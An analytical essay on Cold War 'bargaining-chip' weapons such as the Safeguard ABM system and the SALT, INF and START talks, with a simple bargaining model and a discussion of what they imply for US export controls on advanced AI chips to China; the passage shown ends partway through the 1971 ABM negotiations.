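# Bargaining-chip weapons in Cold War arms control and their lessons for export controls on AI chips

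## Background: the weapons, the arms talks and the AI chip controls

A bargaining-chip weapon is one that a state builds or keeps at least partly so that it can give the weapon up in a negotiation. During the Cold War, successive US administrations used this idea to defend expensive and often unpopular weapons programs in Congress. They argued that the Soviet Union would make concessions to get rid of a weapon the United States had, but would offer nothing for one Congress had already cancelled. Supporters of this argument usually cite the 1972 treaty on missile defences and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, is more doubtful, suggesting that Soviet worries about cost may have mattered as much as the US weapons did to the first treaty, and a change of leader in Moscow at least as much to the second.

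The same reasoning now extends to export controls. In October 2022 the United States began to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. A government that imposes such a restriction can in principle offer to lift it in exchange for a concession. Whether the rival would make one depends on several conditions, including whether it wants the restriction lifted and believes that the restriction would otherwise stay.

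### Missiles, warheads and missile defences

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for a few minutes and then coasts to its target along a high arc. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is based on land, often in an underground concrete silo, and has a range above 5,500 kilometres. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) does much the same job from a submarine, which is far harder for an enemy to find. A cruise missile is more like a small pilotless aircraft. It has a jet engine and flies at low altitude, so radar detects it late. A ground-launched cruise missile (GLCM) is launched from a land vehicle.

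Stopping a ballistic missile is hard, mainly because it arrives so fast. Baucom (1989), in *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative*, traces the American effort back to the German V-2 rockets that hit London from September 1944. The Allies considered firing a curtain of artillery shells in front of each incoming rocket. They dropped the idea after calculating that they would need 320,000 shells to be likely to destroy one rocket, and that about 2 per cent of the shells would fall unexploded on London and do more damage than the V-2. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system uses radars to track the incoming warhead and interceptor missiles to destroy it. Opponents of the American system doubted that anything so complex would work. According to the National Security Archive at George Washington University, they also feared that each side would respond to the other's defences with more missiles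 and warheads.

Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) were one way of getting more warheads. A MIRVed missile carries several, and each goes to its own target. This alarmed people because of the danger of a first strike, which to strategists meant more than shooting first. The physicist Ralph Lapp, a veteran of the wartime atomic bomb project, explained on National Educational Radio's *Behind the SALT Talks* in the autumn of 1970 that a first strike destroys so many of the enemy's strategic weapons that the return fire does no unacceptable damage. Such an attack is the extreme case of counterforce, the policy of aiming at an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.

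A missile with one warhead can destroy at most one missile in its silo, so an attacker uses up its own force at least as fast as it destroys the enemy's. A missile with six warheads can attack six silos. Suppose two countries have 100 silo-based missiles each, and a warhead destroys the silo it is aimed at four times out of five. With single warheads, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 80 silos, which leaves it with no missiles and its enemy with 20. With six warheads per missile, the attacker can send two warheads to every silo using only 34 missiles, which raises the chance of destroying each silo to 96 per cent. It destroys about 96 silos and still has 66 missiles, with 396 warheads. If the defender's missiles are MIRVed too, they become more valuable targets, since two warheads can eliminate six. In a crisis, each side would then have a reason to fire before it lost its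 missiles on the ground.

Lapp did a similar calculation with real forces. The Soviet Union had about 300 of its largest ICBM, the SS-9. If each carried six or seven warheads, they could deliver about 2,000 in total, two for each of the 1,000 American Minuteman ICBMs. A treaty that froze the SS-9 force at 300 would not have prevented this. At the time, the United States was well ahead in multiple-warhead technology. It had begun to deploy Minuteman III missiles, with three warheads each, in North Dakota in June 1970, while the Soviet Union still had tests to do.

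These are calculations on paper, and Lapp doubted that more than half of the Minuteman force would perform to specification if a commander tried to launch it all at once. Such a failure rate weakens the case for striking first but doesn't remove it. If half of the attacker's 34 missiles failed in the example above, the rest would still destroy about 48 silos, more than one for each of the 34 missiles. The submarines at sea would survive either way. When accurate Soviet MIRVed missiles appeared in 1973, experts disagreed about how serious the danger to Minuteman was but agreed that the United States should try to reduce it, according to Bennett in *SALT II and the Soviet First-Strike Threat*.

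### The arms talks, 1969–1993

The two governments opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in Helsinki on 17 November 1969 and signed the SALT I agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each side two defensive sites with up to 100 launchers at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. An interim agreement froze the numbers of ICBM and SLBM launchers for five years.

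SALT II followed on 18 June 1979. It set equal ceilings on missile launchers and bombers, with a lower ceiling for MIRVed missiles, but the US Senate never approved it.

Talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), most of which were based in or near Europe, began in 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out in late 1983, when the first new American missiles arrived in Europe, and returned in 1985. The INF Treaty of 8 December 1987 banned all land-based ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

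The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) took from 1982 to 31 July 1991 to negotiate. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules, on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. The United States and Russia signed START II on 3 January 1993, after less than a year of talks. It would have cut each side's warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 and banned MIRVed ICBMs.

What the talks counted changed over time. SALT I counted launchers, because satellites could see silos and submarines but not the number of warheads inside a missile. The economist Thomas Schelling, one of the founders of arms control theory, complained in 1985 that negotiators had argued over numbers of weapons while the race continued in accuracy, readiness and warheads per target. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that Schelling misread the governments' aims. In his account, they used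 arms control to contain wider threats to the two powers' dominance, such as the spread of nuclear weapons to other states, and Washington kept improving its arsenal so that its allies would keep trusting its protection. If Cameron is right, some of the weapons that officials called tradable also served to reassure allies, which made them harder to give away.

### What remains of the treaties in late 2026

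None of these limits is in force. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and Russia responded by abandoning START II, which had never taken effect. START I expired in 2009. The United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a cruise missile that the treaty banned. That left New START, a 2010 agreement that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) pointed out that week, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, that the two countries had no bilateral limit on their long-range nuclear arms for the first time in decades. They mentioned reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, and saw little agreement on what might come next.

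Six months later nothing had. Moscow had offered to keep observing the main limits, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026) reported that China and Russia announced afterwards that the three had agreed on a declaration that a nuclear war should never be fought. But China has less reason than the other two to accept a limit on warhead numbers, because it has a little over 600 and they have more than 5,000 each, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) observed. The three governments will next discuss reducing nuclear risks, according to the Arms Control Association's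 *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Risk reduction usually covers hotlines and advance notice of missile tests rather than cuts in warheads.

### Where the phrase comes from

People spoke of bargaining chips well before they applied the phrase to missile defences. The earliest example that contributors to a linguists' mailing list could find is from a Canadian newspaper of 9 May 1953, which reported that the Soviet Union was holding up a treaty on Austria to use it as a bargaining chip in disputes elsewhere (Clements, 2004, *Bargaining Chip (1960, 1964)*). By March 1960 an American columnist was using the phrase in connection with military strength, writing that any decline in US deterrent power would deprive the West of bargaining chips at Geneva (Bapopik, 2004, *Bargaining Chip (1960, 1964)*). One contributor noted that the early examples all come from diplomacy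 and labour relations (Baragona, 2004, *Bargaining chip*). The lexicographer Pearsons (2002), in *Bargaining Chip*, thinks that somebody coined the phrase by analogy with gambling chips, which a player puts on the table knowing that they may be lost.

The phrase "bargaining chip" became common in the US debate around the Senate's votes on Safeguard, President Nixon's ABM system, in 1969 and 1970. In 1969 Senator John Stennis was already defending the system partly by arguing that it would strengthen Nixon's position in the coming talks. By the summer of 1970, with SALT under way, the administration was telling members of Congress that it needed Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and the system's opponents blamed that argument for their defeat in August, as Baucom reports. On the radio a few months later, Lapp called the argument phoney. He thought it was a bad trade to give up the ABM system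 for a freeze on SS-9 launchers with no limit on MIRV.

After that, the phrase was applied to almost everything. In *The bargaining chip theory* (The Christian Science Monitor, December 1982), a former participant in the talks recalled that supporters of virtually every strategic weapon of the SALT decade had at some point called it a bargaining chip, and that the Pentagon had deployed all of these weapons in quantity except the ABM system. The political scientist Hayes had already called the phrase "a label, not a precise concept" in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* (1974). It could cover a new weapon, an obsolete one that nobody wanted to retire without getting something in return, or troops already stationed in Europe.

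### AI chips and export controls

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of the computation in training or running an AI model. Developers link thousands of these chips together in data centres, so how fast a chip passes data to others matters as well as how fast it calculates. The American company Nvidia designs many of the most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them using equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

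An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, issues licences for AI chips and most other goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS keeps a list that describes controlled goods by their technical features. If a product fits a description and the rules require a licence for its destination, the seller has to apply, and BIS may approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS can also announce beforehand that it will refuse a certain type of application unless there is a strong reason not to, a policy known as a presumption of denial. Some of the rules also cover goods that foreign factories make with US technology, so BIS can stop a plant in Taiwan from filling a Chinese order.

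BIS issued its main rules on China on 7 October 2022. They required a licence for AI chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing performance and data-transfer speed, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. They also restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers and the sale of equipment to Chinese factories that produce advanced semiconductors, and they barred Americans from helping such factories without a licence. BIS said China could use advanced computing to design weapons, including nuclear ones, and to speed up military decisions in war. It also cited surveillance and human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States was no longer content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies and wanted as large a lead as possible.

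The rules were based on numerical thresholds, so Nvidia could design chips to stay under them. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower data transfer. BIS rewrote the thresholds in October 2023 to close that gap, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit under the new ones. Thresholds also let a government loosen the controls gradually, by moving one threshold or licensing a single model of AI chip without changing the rest.

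The Biden administration did not present the chip controls as something to trade. During Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's visit to Beijing in August 2023, Chinese officials asked her to ease them. She refused and told reporters that the United States does not negotiate on matters of national security.

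## The bargaining-chip argument and its five conditions

### What counts as a bargaining chip

As Hayes used the term, whether a weapon is a bargaining chip depends on its owner's reasons for having it, not on the hardware. Most owners have several reasons at once. As a practical test, a weapon is a bargaining chip if its owner would give it up for a concession that the rival could plausibly make, and is holding out for one, even if the weapon also serves other purposes. Political scientists soon took up the idea, among them Bresler and Gray (1977), in *The bargaining chip and SALT*.

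A state that keeps a weapon purely to deter attack would refuse such an offer, because it expects the weapon to protect it better than any concession the rival might make. A hedge is closer to a bargaining chip, and officials often conflate the two. It is insurance against a bad outcome, such as the failure of the talks, and its owner can drop it once the danger has passed, even if the rival gives nothing in return. In the Pentagon's annual report for fiscal 1975, which Hayes quotes, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger asked for several research programs as "hedges against the unknown outcome of SALT II" and also called specific weapons programs "the coin of this particular realm". A program can serve both purposes while talks continue. If they collapse, it becomes more valuable as a hedge but can no longer be traded.

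A government can threaten to build a weapon without spending anything, and it can easily drop the threat. A bargaining chip is a weapon already in development, with money being spent and parts being tested, so it will arrive unless someone stops it.

Linkage means making a deal on one issue depend on another, unrelated one. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagines two countries negotiating over tariffs on cheese and cars, where one country threatens to raise some other tariff purely as a punishment. Cancelling a missile in return for cheaper grain would be linkage in this sense, but cancelling it in return for a limit on the rival's missiles would not, because both halves of that bargain concern the same military balance.

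Linkage can make a bargain possible when neither issue offers one alone. Schelling describes two projects that each cost 3 and are each worth 4 to the first party and 2 to the second. Each project must be carried out by one party alone, and neither party can pay the other in cash. If they discuss the projects separately, the first party ends up doing both, since the second would lose by doing either. But if the first party can tie the projects together and convincingly threaten to abandon both, the second will do one at a cost of 3 to get both, which are together worth 4 to it.

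### The five conditions

For the argument that administrations put to Congress to be right, five things have to be true.

1. The rival wants the item gone.
2. The rival believes that the owner would keep it without a deal.
3. The owner can give it up.
4. The rival has no cheaper answer than paying.
5. The two sides can define the exchange and check it.

A rival will make concessions to remove a weapon only if the weapon worries it, which has little to do with how useful the owner finds the weapon. A defence that its own engineers doubt may still alarm planners on the other side, who have to assume that it might work. The owner's officials have to guess how alarmed the rival is, and those defending a program have an incentive to guess high. What a rival wants also depends on whether it is ahead or behind. *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* (Cooper, 2025) illustrates this with proposals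 to freeze nuclear forces. In 1967 the United States was well ahead and President Johnson proposed a freeze, which the Soviet Union rejected. By the early 1980s Moscow had the larger arsenal and favoured a freeze, and President Reagan opposed it. Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, admits that this leaves out domestic politics and much else. Still, it suggests that a state that is catching up may prefer to keep building, however much it dislikes the weapon its rival offers to give up.

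The rival also has to believe that the weapon is coming. Schelling distinguishes threats that only tell the other side what one would do anyway from threats to do something one would have no reason to do when the time came. He returned to this problem in the 1960s in *The Art of Commitment*, where he wrote that the hard threats to make are those that commit a country to an action it might prefer not to take. An unpopular weapon raises this problem, and calling the weapon a bargaining chip makes it worse. The former SALT participant who wrote in The Christian Science Monitor in 1982 thought the label "the surest sign of a weapon system in trouble". He cited two former chief negotiators, Gerard Smith and Paul Warnke, who had recently pointed out that a weapon the country needs can stand on its own merits. Soviet officials could follow these debates as easily as Americans could.

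A bargaining chip can sometimes win concessions even when its funding is doubtful. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1922, in Hayes's account, the United States gave up a huge shipbuilding program that Congress was very unlikely to fund at its original level. Britain was short of money and feared a naval race, so it accepted a fleet no larger than the American one. But the British concessions were small, consisting largely of scrapping battleships and heavy cruisers that new technology had already made obsolete.

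It is just as important that the rival can stop the weapon by making concessions. For a threat of harm to work as coercion, Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the harm "has to be avoidable by accommodation". Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, thought the same chapter applied to the nuclear negotiations with Iran, and picked out a passage in which Schelling insists that a threat needs a matching assurance. If the rival expects the weapon to arrive whatever concessions it makes, it has little reason to make them. Yet the owner makes a program believable by pushing it forward and defending it in public, which also entrenches the program by gathering supporters who will fight cancellation. A president may also offer to give up something that allies or the legislature insist on keeping.

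Instead of making concessions, the rival can build a countermeasure, enlarge its own forces, or wait and hope that the owner's legislature cancels the program. Woolf points out that the Soviet Union expanded some of its capabilities during the Cold War while it agreed to limit others. Some American officials have answered that the United States can make an arms race too expensive for anyone else. In May 2020 Marshall Billingslea, President Trump's arms control envoy, said that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". Woolf replies that a large economy shows what a country could spend, not what voters would approve or what the military would choose to buy. Cooper's claim is more modest. He wants the United States to build just enough to convince its rivals that a race would end in stalemate, so that building more would no longer look like a solution.

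Lastly, the bargain needs written terms that both sides can check. Schelling observes that people often cannot see whether the other party has done what they care about, so they settle for something visible. An employer pays a salesman a commission on sales because effort is hard to measure. Arms negotiators counted launchers for much the same reason. The gap between what they count and what matters leaves each side room to regain what it conceded. One remedy is to proceed in small steps. If two people each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other gives too, whoever pays first risks the whole sum. If they take turns making small contributions, neither risks more than one contribution at a time. Countries can dismantle missiles a few at a time for the same reason. A research program is harder to give up in steps, because scientists keep the knowledge they have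 gained.

### A model with three numbers

Let K be the value to the owner of keeping the weapon, R the rival's gain from having it removed, and A the cost of the rival's cheapest countermeasure. The owner will not accept less than K. The rival will not pay more than R, which is all that it gains, and it will not pay more than A either, because for that amount it can protect itself without a deal. The limit on each side is its reservation price. A trade is possible only if there is a price between the two:

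K < price < the smaller of R and A

Suppose, for illustration, that K is 20, R is 60 and A is 35, in arbitrary units. The owner wants a concession worth at least 20 and the rival will concede at most 35, so any concession between those values leaves both better off. In this example, the owner would gain nothing by making the weapon more frightening. If R rose from 60 to 100, the rival would still concede no more than 35, as long as the same countermeasure worked.

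If K rises to 40, no bargaining range is left, because the owner wants more than the rival would ever give. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about the weapon. Suppose the weapon will be worth 70 in service and will cost 50 to build, so that K is 20 when work starts. Once the owner has spent 20 of the 50, it needs to spend only another 30 to get something worth 70, which raises K to 40.

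If K is again 20, but the legislature is so divided that both governments give the weapon an even chance of surviving without a deal, the owner loses only 10 on average by giving it up. The rival faces an even chance of having to spend 35, so it will offer concessions worth up to 17.5. Both ends of the range have halved, so the owner can still get a deal, but for much smaller concessions.

That ceiling of 17.5 assumes the rival can wait for the vote before it starts on the countermeasure. If the countermeasure takes many years to build, the rival may have to decide at once whether to spend 35 for certain or accept an even chance of losing 60, an average loss of 30. Accepting the risk has the lower average loss, so the rival would give up as much as 30 to remove it. A weapon that may never exist can therefore win a large concession from a rival that needs a long time to prepare.

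None of this determines where in the range the price will fall. Schelling thought that depended on tactics, above all on the ability to bind oneself. He imagines a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Paying even $16,001 would then cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away, and a seller who knows about the bet does best to accept $16,000. Union leaders do something similar when they stir up their members before a wage negotiation to the point where the leaders could not accept less than $2 an hour even if they wanted to.

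A bargaining chip can go unsold even when a trade would benefit both sides, because each side can bind itself in advance to a price limit, and the two limits may be incompatible. In the first example, an owner that had bound itself to refuse anything below 34 would take nearly all the gain. But if the rival had also bound itself to pay no more than 21, there would be no deal. The owner would keep a weapon worth 20 to it and the rival would spend 35 on a countermeasure, although both would have been better off trading at 28.

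Schelling and Cooper mean different things by bargaining power. Cooper compares arms talks to a wage negotiation in a tight labour market or a house sale in a seller's market, where the side with better alternatives gets the concessions and a seller who is desperate should not tell the buyer's agent. Schelling denied that strength, wealth or skill always helps, and wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because a party that cannot back down leaves the choice to the other. The two views are compatible in the model, where the alternatives to a deal set the ends of the bargaining range and the ability to bind oneself helps to decide where in that range the deal falls.

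A very favorable agreement may not last, because a rival that has made nearly all the concessions it is willing to make has little reason to keep the agreement once its situation improves. In Woolf's view, Russia accepted START II's terms when it was weak and later withdrew so that it could rebuild its position.

In the model, a concession is worth the same to both sides, which is rarely true. If a limit on the rival's missiles is a loss of 30 to the rival and a gain of 50 to the owner, they can strike a deal even when K is 40. Much of a negotiator's job is finding such concessions. In *Political Negotiation as a Process of Modifying Utilities*, Iklé and Leites (1961) warned that price theory and game theory may give at best broad generalizations about political negotiation, and as their title suggests, what the parties want can change while they talk. Nobody could have measured K for a real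 missile, but the numbers are useful for seeing the direction of each factor's effect.

### A weapon the owner wants, but not too much

Woolf thinks the usual defence of the American ABM program is contradictory, because a weapon cannot be both proof of commitment and an expendable bargaining chip. Some people say the program got the Soviet Union to negotiate by showing how committed Washington was to missile defence, while others say Washington could trade it away.

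She is right at the extremes. If K is below zero, the owner would be better off without the weapon and would eventually cancel it for nothing, so a rival that knows this has no reason to offer anything. If K is above 35 in the example, the rival should believe the owner will build the weapon, but it will not concede enough to stop it. Between these extremes, an owner can without contradiction intend to build the weapon and be willing to trade it away. A family that is happy in its house will likewise stay if offers are too low, but may sell for a good enough one. An owner with a K of 20 would build the weapon if the talks failed and would prefer a deal at 30. But this middle range can be narrow, and weapons do not stay in it for long.

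K also depends on whose valuation counts. A president may value a missile at 10 while the service that would operate it values it at 50 and half the legislature thinks it worse than useless. The rival then has to guess whose view will prevail. American presidents with an unpopular weapon were often in the opposite position to Schelling's union leaders, because their own side was pressing them to give it up for nothing.

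A government that commits itself to build a weapon it does not want has to make the commitment conditional. An unconditional commitment might be believable, but it would give the rival no reason to make concessions. In one of the two-player games in Schelling's essay, a player can get his way only by combining a threat with a promise, committing himself in either case to do the opposite of what he would otherwise choose. With weapons, a government usually has to make only one of the two credible. If it wants the weapon, its threat to build is already credible, but it has to convince the rival that it will stop in return for concessions. If it does not want the weapon, its promise to stop is credible, but it has to convince the rival that it would otherwise continue.

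Treaties and inspections help a country commit to the promise, but much less helps it commit to the threat because, as Schelling remarks, neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way of committing themselves. Public opinion can sometimes commit them, and so can a law that the negotiators have no power to change.

The reasons officials give for a weapon can also make it easier or harder to trade. Schelling argues that a negotiator who is about to concede needs an excuse, preferably an interpretation of his earlier position that means he is not conceding at all. Officials who justify a missile as an answer to a particular enemy force have such an excuse if the enemy agrees to reduce that force. Officials who have said the country needs the missile whatever the enemy does will find it much harder to explain trading it.

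### Cooper and Woolf on the evidence

It is much harder to tell whether any of this worked in practice. Cooper thinks it did. He wants Washington to revive the dual-track approach, by which he means any policy of building up weapons while proposing limits on them. In its narrow sense, the term means preparing to deploy a weapon by a stated date while offering to limit or cancel it by agreement. The ABM, INF and START treaties all followed American buildups, and former US officials told Cooper that the missile deployments in Europe had made Soviet negotiators bargain seriously. He calls the case circumstantial but compelling.

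Cooper also thinks the United States has recently been doing things in the wrong order. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, proposed in 2022 that Washington pledge to develop no new tactical nuclear weapons, withdraw those it keeps in Europe, and then negotiate a treaty on such weapons with Moscow. Cooper objects that the first two steps are the concessions Washington could trade in the negotiation. Russia, which has at least ten times as many of these weapons, would have no reason to bargain if Washington had already made them.

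Woolf made the case against this kind of history five years before Cooper wrote. She argues that people who credit the weapons start with a successful treaty, look for military spending in the years before it, and conclude that the spending produced the treaty. They will nearly always find some, because the United States was modernizing its nuclear forces for most of the Cold War. Besides Soviet budgets and the change of leader in Moscow, she points to domestic politics and the limits of Soviet technology. She also notes that the START talks made no progress while US defence spending rose by 34 per cent between 1981 and 1986. Cooper instead stresses that the eventual treaty was much what the Reagan administration had told Congress the buildup would achieve.

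Cooper replies that Woolf concentrates on budgets, when fear of particular weapons may have mattered more than total spending. He adds that her other causes may not be separate from the buildup, since the cost of the arms race could have helped bring a reformer to power in Moscow. This is reasonable, but he offers it only as a possibility, and he acknowledges in a footnote that some recent scholars doubt that the arms race of the 1980s drove the Soviet economy to collapse. He accepts that leaders, economies and technology all matter, and says only that they usually matter less than hard power. He bases that ranking on foreign policy theory, citing a textbook he co-wrote, and not on Soviet evidence.

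His interviews have a similar limit. American negotiators can report how the Soviet delegation behaved when it returned to the talks, but they did not witness the Soviet leadership's decision to send it. Woolf shows only that the weapons may have been unnecessary, and she says that nobody can rerun the ABM talks without the American program.

They may also be arguing about a question that has no answer. If a Soviet concession required both an American missile and a new Soviet leader, it makes little sense to ask which deserves more credit. A government deciding whether to pay for a weapon needs to know only whether the same concession would have come without it. The best evidence would be Soviet records of what the leadership feared and what it was willing to offer before and after the votes in Congress. The failures also matter, and a history that starts from the signed treaties will miss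 every weapon that Washington called a bargaining chip but never managed to trade.

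## Belief that a weapon will be built: Safeguard and the 1972 ABM Treaty

Safeguard only partly supports the bargaining-chip argument. As the argument predicts, the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defences while the United States was building Safeguard. But the second condition requires the rival to expect the program to continue if there is no deal, and for most of the negotiation anyone who followed American politics could see that Congress might stop it.

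### Glassboro and Sentinel

President Johnson wanted to avoid a race in missile defences, which promised to be expensive and unpopular, but he feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States held back alone. According to Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an agreement with Moscow would have solved both problems. At the summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why ABM systems were destabilizing. Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive (2021). He was also annoyed, because McNamara had recently said in a speech that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, and Kosygin concluded that the Americans took a commercial approach. Johnson replied that he wanted to discuss offensive weapons too, according to the State Department's summary of the talks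 (Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*), but Kosygin did not agree to negotiate.

Six weeks later Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, told an American official that it had been a mistake to have McNamara speak before so many people instead of to Kosygin alone. He also hinted at a long debate inside the Soviet government, in which opponents of an agreement could make technical arguments that no diplomat could dispute. The official's record, published by the National Security Archive, suggests that the rebuff at Glassboro reflected division within the Soviet government rather than a settled policy.

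Later in 1967 McNamara announced Sentinel, a thin defence of American cities against Chinese missiles. The original aim was to protect the whole country from a Soviet attack, but that was too expensive and the technology was not good enough. The Senate supported Sentinel, voting 52 to 34 on 24 June 1968 against an amendment that would have held back ABM money for a year, according to Voteview's *90th Congress > Senate > Vote 469*. In July Johnson announced that the Soviet Union had agreed to talks on strategic weapons, as Garrity and Mahan recount in *Nixon and Arms Control*.

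That sequence is good evidence for the bargaining-chip argument, since Moscow may have been waiting to see whether Congress would pay. But it is only one coincidence of dates, and the Soviet government had been debating the question for at least a year. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968 delayed the talks until Nixon was president.

### What Safeguard was for

In March 1969 Nixon's administration replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, a plan for twelve sites. The first two, at Grand Forks in North Dakota and Malmstrom in Montana, would protect Minuteman missiles. The rest would give the whole country a thin defence against accidental launches and against China, which had no ICBMs in service yet. Ronald Spiers, a State Department official, wrote in a briefing memorandum the following January that the Pentagon wanted $1.5 billion for fiscal 1971, $2 billion for 1972 and up to $2.3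 billion in any later year, and that the defence against China would not work until every part of it was in place (Spiers, 1970, *NSC Discussion of SAFEGUARD*).

So the program's main purpose had changed twice in two years, which is why Woolf doubts that it conveyed much commitment. Another purpose, which officials mentioned less often at first, was leverage in the coming talks. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, treats this as the main reason for Safeguard. That looks too simple for 1969, because the White House papers that Burr (2001) collected in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* suggest that the White House then wanted at least part of the system for its own sake. In May of that year Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told the president that a complete ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest". Without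 American defences, he reasoned, the Soviet Union could retaliate more heavily after a US first strike, and a president who knew this might be less resolute in a crisis.

By 1971 the Nixon administration had mostly stopped believing that Safeguard was militarily useful. In January two members of Kissinger's staff reported that, if the Soviet threat in 1979 matched the worst estimate, four Safeguard sites would save only about 10 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In August Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the US delegation to the arms talks, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". He was sticking to them because the administration had already asked Congress for the money and because they put pressure on the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, still valued the program highly. Maurer writes that they believed American computing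 and electronics would eventually produce a defence far better than anything the Soviet Union could build.

### The Senate votes of 1969 and 1970

Many of Safeguard's opponents did not object to missile defence itself. Senators Philip Hart and John Sherman Cooper wanted to fund research but forbid deployment. Edmund Muskie supported them in a speech in the Congressional Record, warning that deploying a system too early would bring costs and consequences that Americans would regret. Others doubted that such a limited defence would be useful against a Soviet first strike. Nitze, who lobbied for the program alongside former secretary of state Dean Acheson, thought that much of the opposition was really disillusionment with the Vietnam War.

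On 6 August 1969, the Senate voted 89 to 11 against a proposal by Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican from Maine, to ban both research and deployment. Hart and Cooper's supporters feared that their own amendment would narrowly fail, so they persuaded her to propose a version that stopped all work on Safeguard but allowed research on other ABM systems. The senators split 50–50 on this version (Voteview, *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54*). Vice President Spiro Agnew then voted against it, making the final count 50–51.

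The tie defeated the amendment without Agnew's vote, because an amendment needs a majority, as Time pointed out in *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style*. Even so, historians often write that Agnew saved the program by breaking the tie. Hart's amendment against deployment failed the same day by 49 to 51, according to Voteview. At the end of June, the Canadian ambassador had told Ottawa to expect a close result, perhaps 51 to 49, in a cable that the University of Toronto has published as *Senate Vote on ABM Deployment*. The Soviet embassy presumably expected a close result too.

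In January 1970, Spiers wrote that if the Russians came to think Safeguard was unlikely to go ahead, their incentive to negotiate limits on both sides might shrink "almost to the vanishing point". He thought that going one step further with the program would help a little, and that delaying the second phase would do no serious harm as long as construction of the first continued. The main danger, he thought, was that Congress would refuse a request for the second phase, because Moscow would take a public defeat as a stronger sign than a quiet delay that Safeguard would not be built.

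The administration asked anyway, and by the summer it was openly defending Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Some senators replied that money for research and development would give the negotiators enough to bargain with. Others answered that unless the United States was committed to deploying the system, it would have nothing to trade for limits on Soviet defences. The second argument won, Woolf reports, but support was weaker for additional sites than for existing ones. On 12 August 1970 the Senate voted 62 to 33 against cutting off development money for the two existing sites (Voteview, *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 482*). An amendment to remove $322.2 million for additional sites failed by only 52 to 47 (Voteview). A Soviet official who saw both votes would have expected the United States to finish two sites and doubted that it would ever build twelve.

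He would also have known, as many senators may not have, that in April 1970 the US delegation had offered, as one option, to limit each side to defending its capital. Burr thinks Nixon and Kissinger may have expected a refusal, which would have helped them ask Congress for more sites. In Maurer's account, Laird and Packard had concluded that Congress would not pay for twelve sites in the near future. They wanted to hold the Soviet Union to whatever Congress would allow the United States, so they came to support the low limits that the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency already favoured. The Soviet delegation quickly showed interest in the capital-only limit, which suited a country that was already building a defence around Moscow. Laird worried that news of this interest would leak and hurt Safeguard in Congress. The news did eventually leak. In August, the month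 of the Senate votes, the Soviet side firmly repeated that it accepted the limit.

The strongest argument in the Senate debate was therefore out of date. Moscow had already accepted very tight limits on its defences, so the United States did not need more sites to trade for those limits. But the administration still lacked a limit on Soviet offensive missiles.

### The May 1971 understanding

In December 1970 the Soviet Union formally proposed to sign an ABM agreement first and leave offensive weapons for later. This would have stopped Safeguard while Soviet missile construction continued. Some American officials liked the idea because they thought neither side would feel pressed to build more missiles once it had no defences to overcome. Nixon and Kissinger refused to separate limits on defences from limits on offensive weapons, because they were counting on Safeguard as leverage to limit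 the Soviet buildup.

Kissinger took the problem to Dobrynin without telling the secretaries of state and defense or Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator. On 9 January 1971 he offered an ABM agreement if the Soviet Union would not start building any more ICBM launchers while the two sides worked on a fuller treaty. By 10 February Dobrynin had confirmed that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, agreed in principle, though it still preferred a deal on ABM systems alone.

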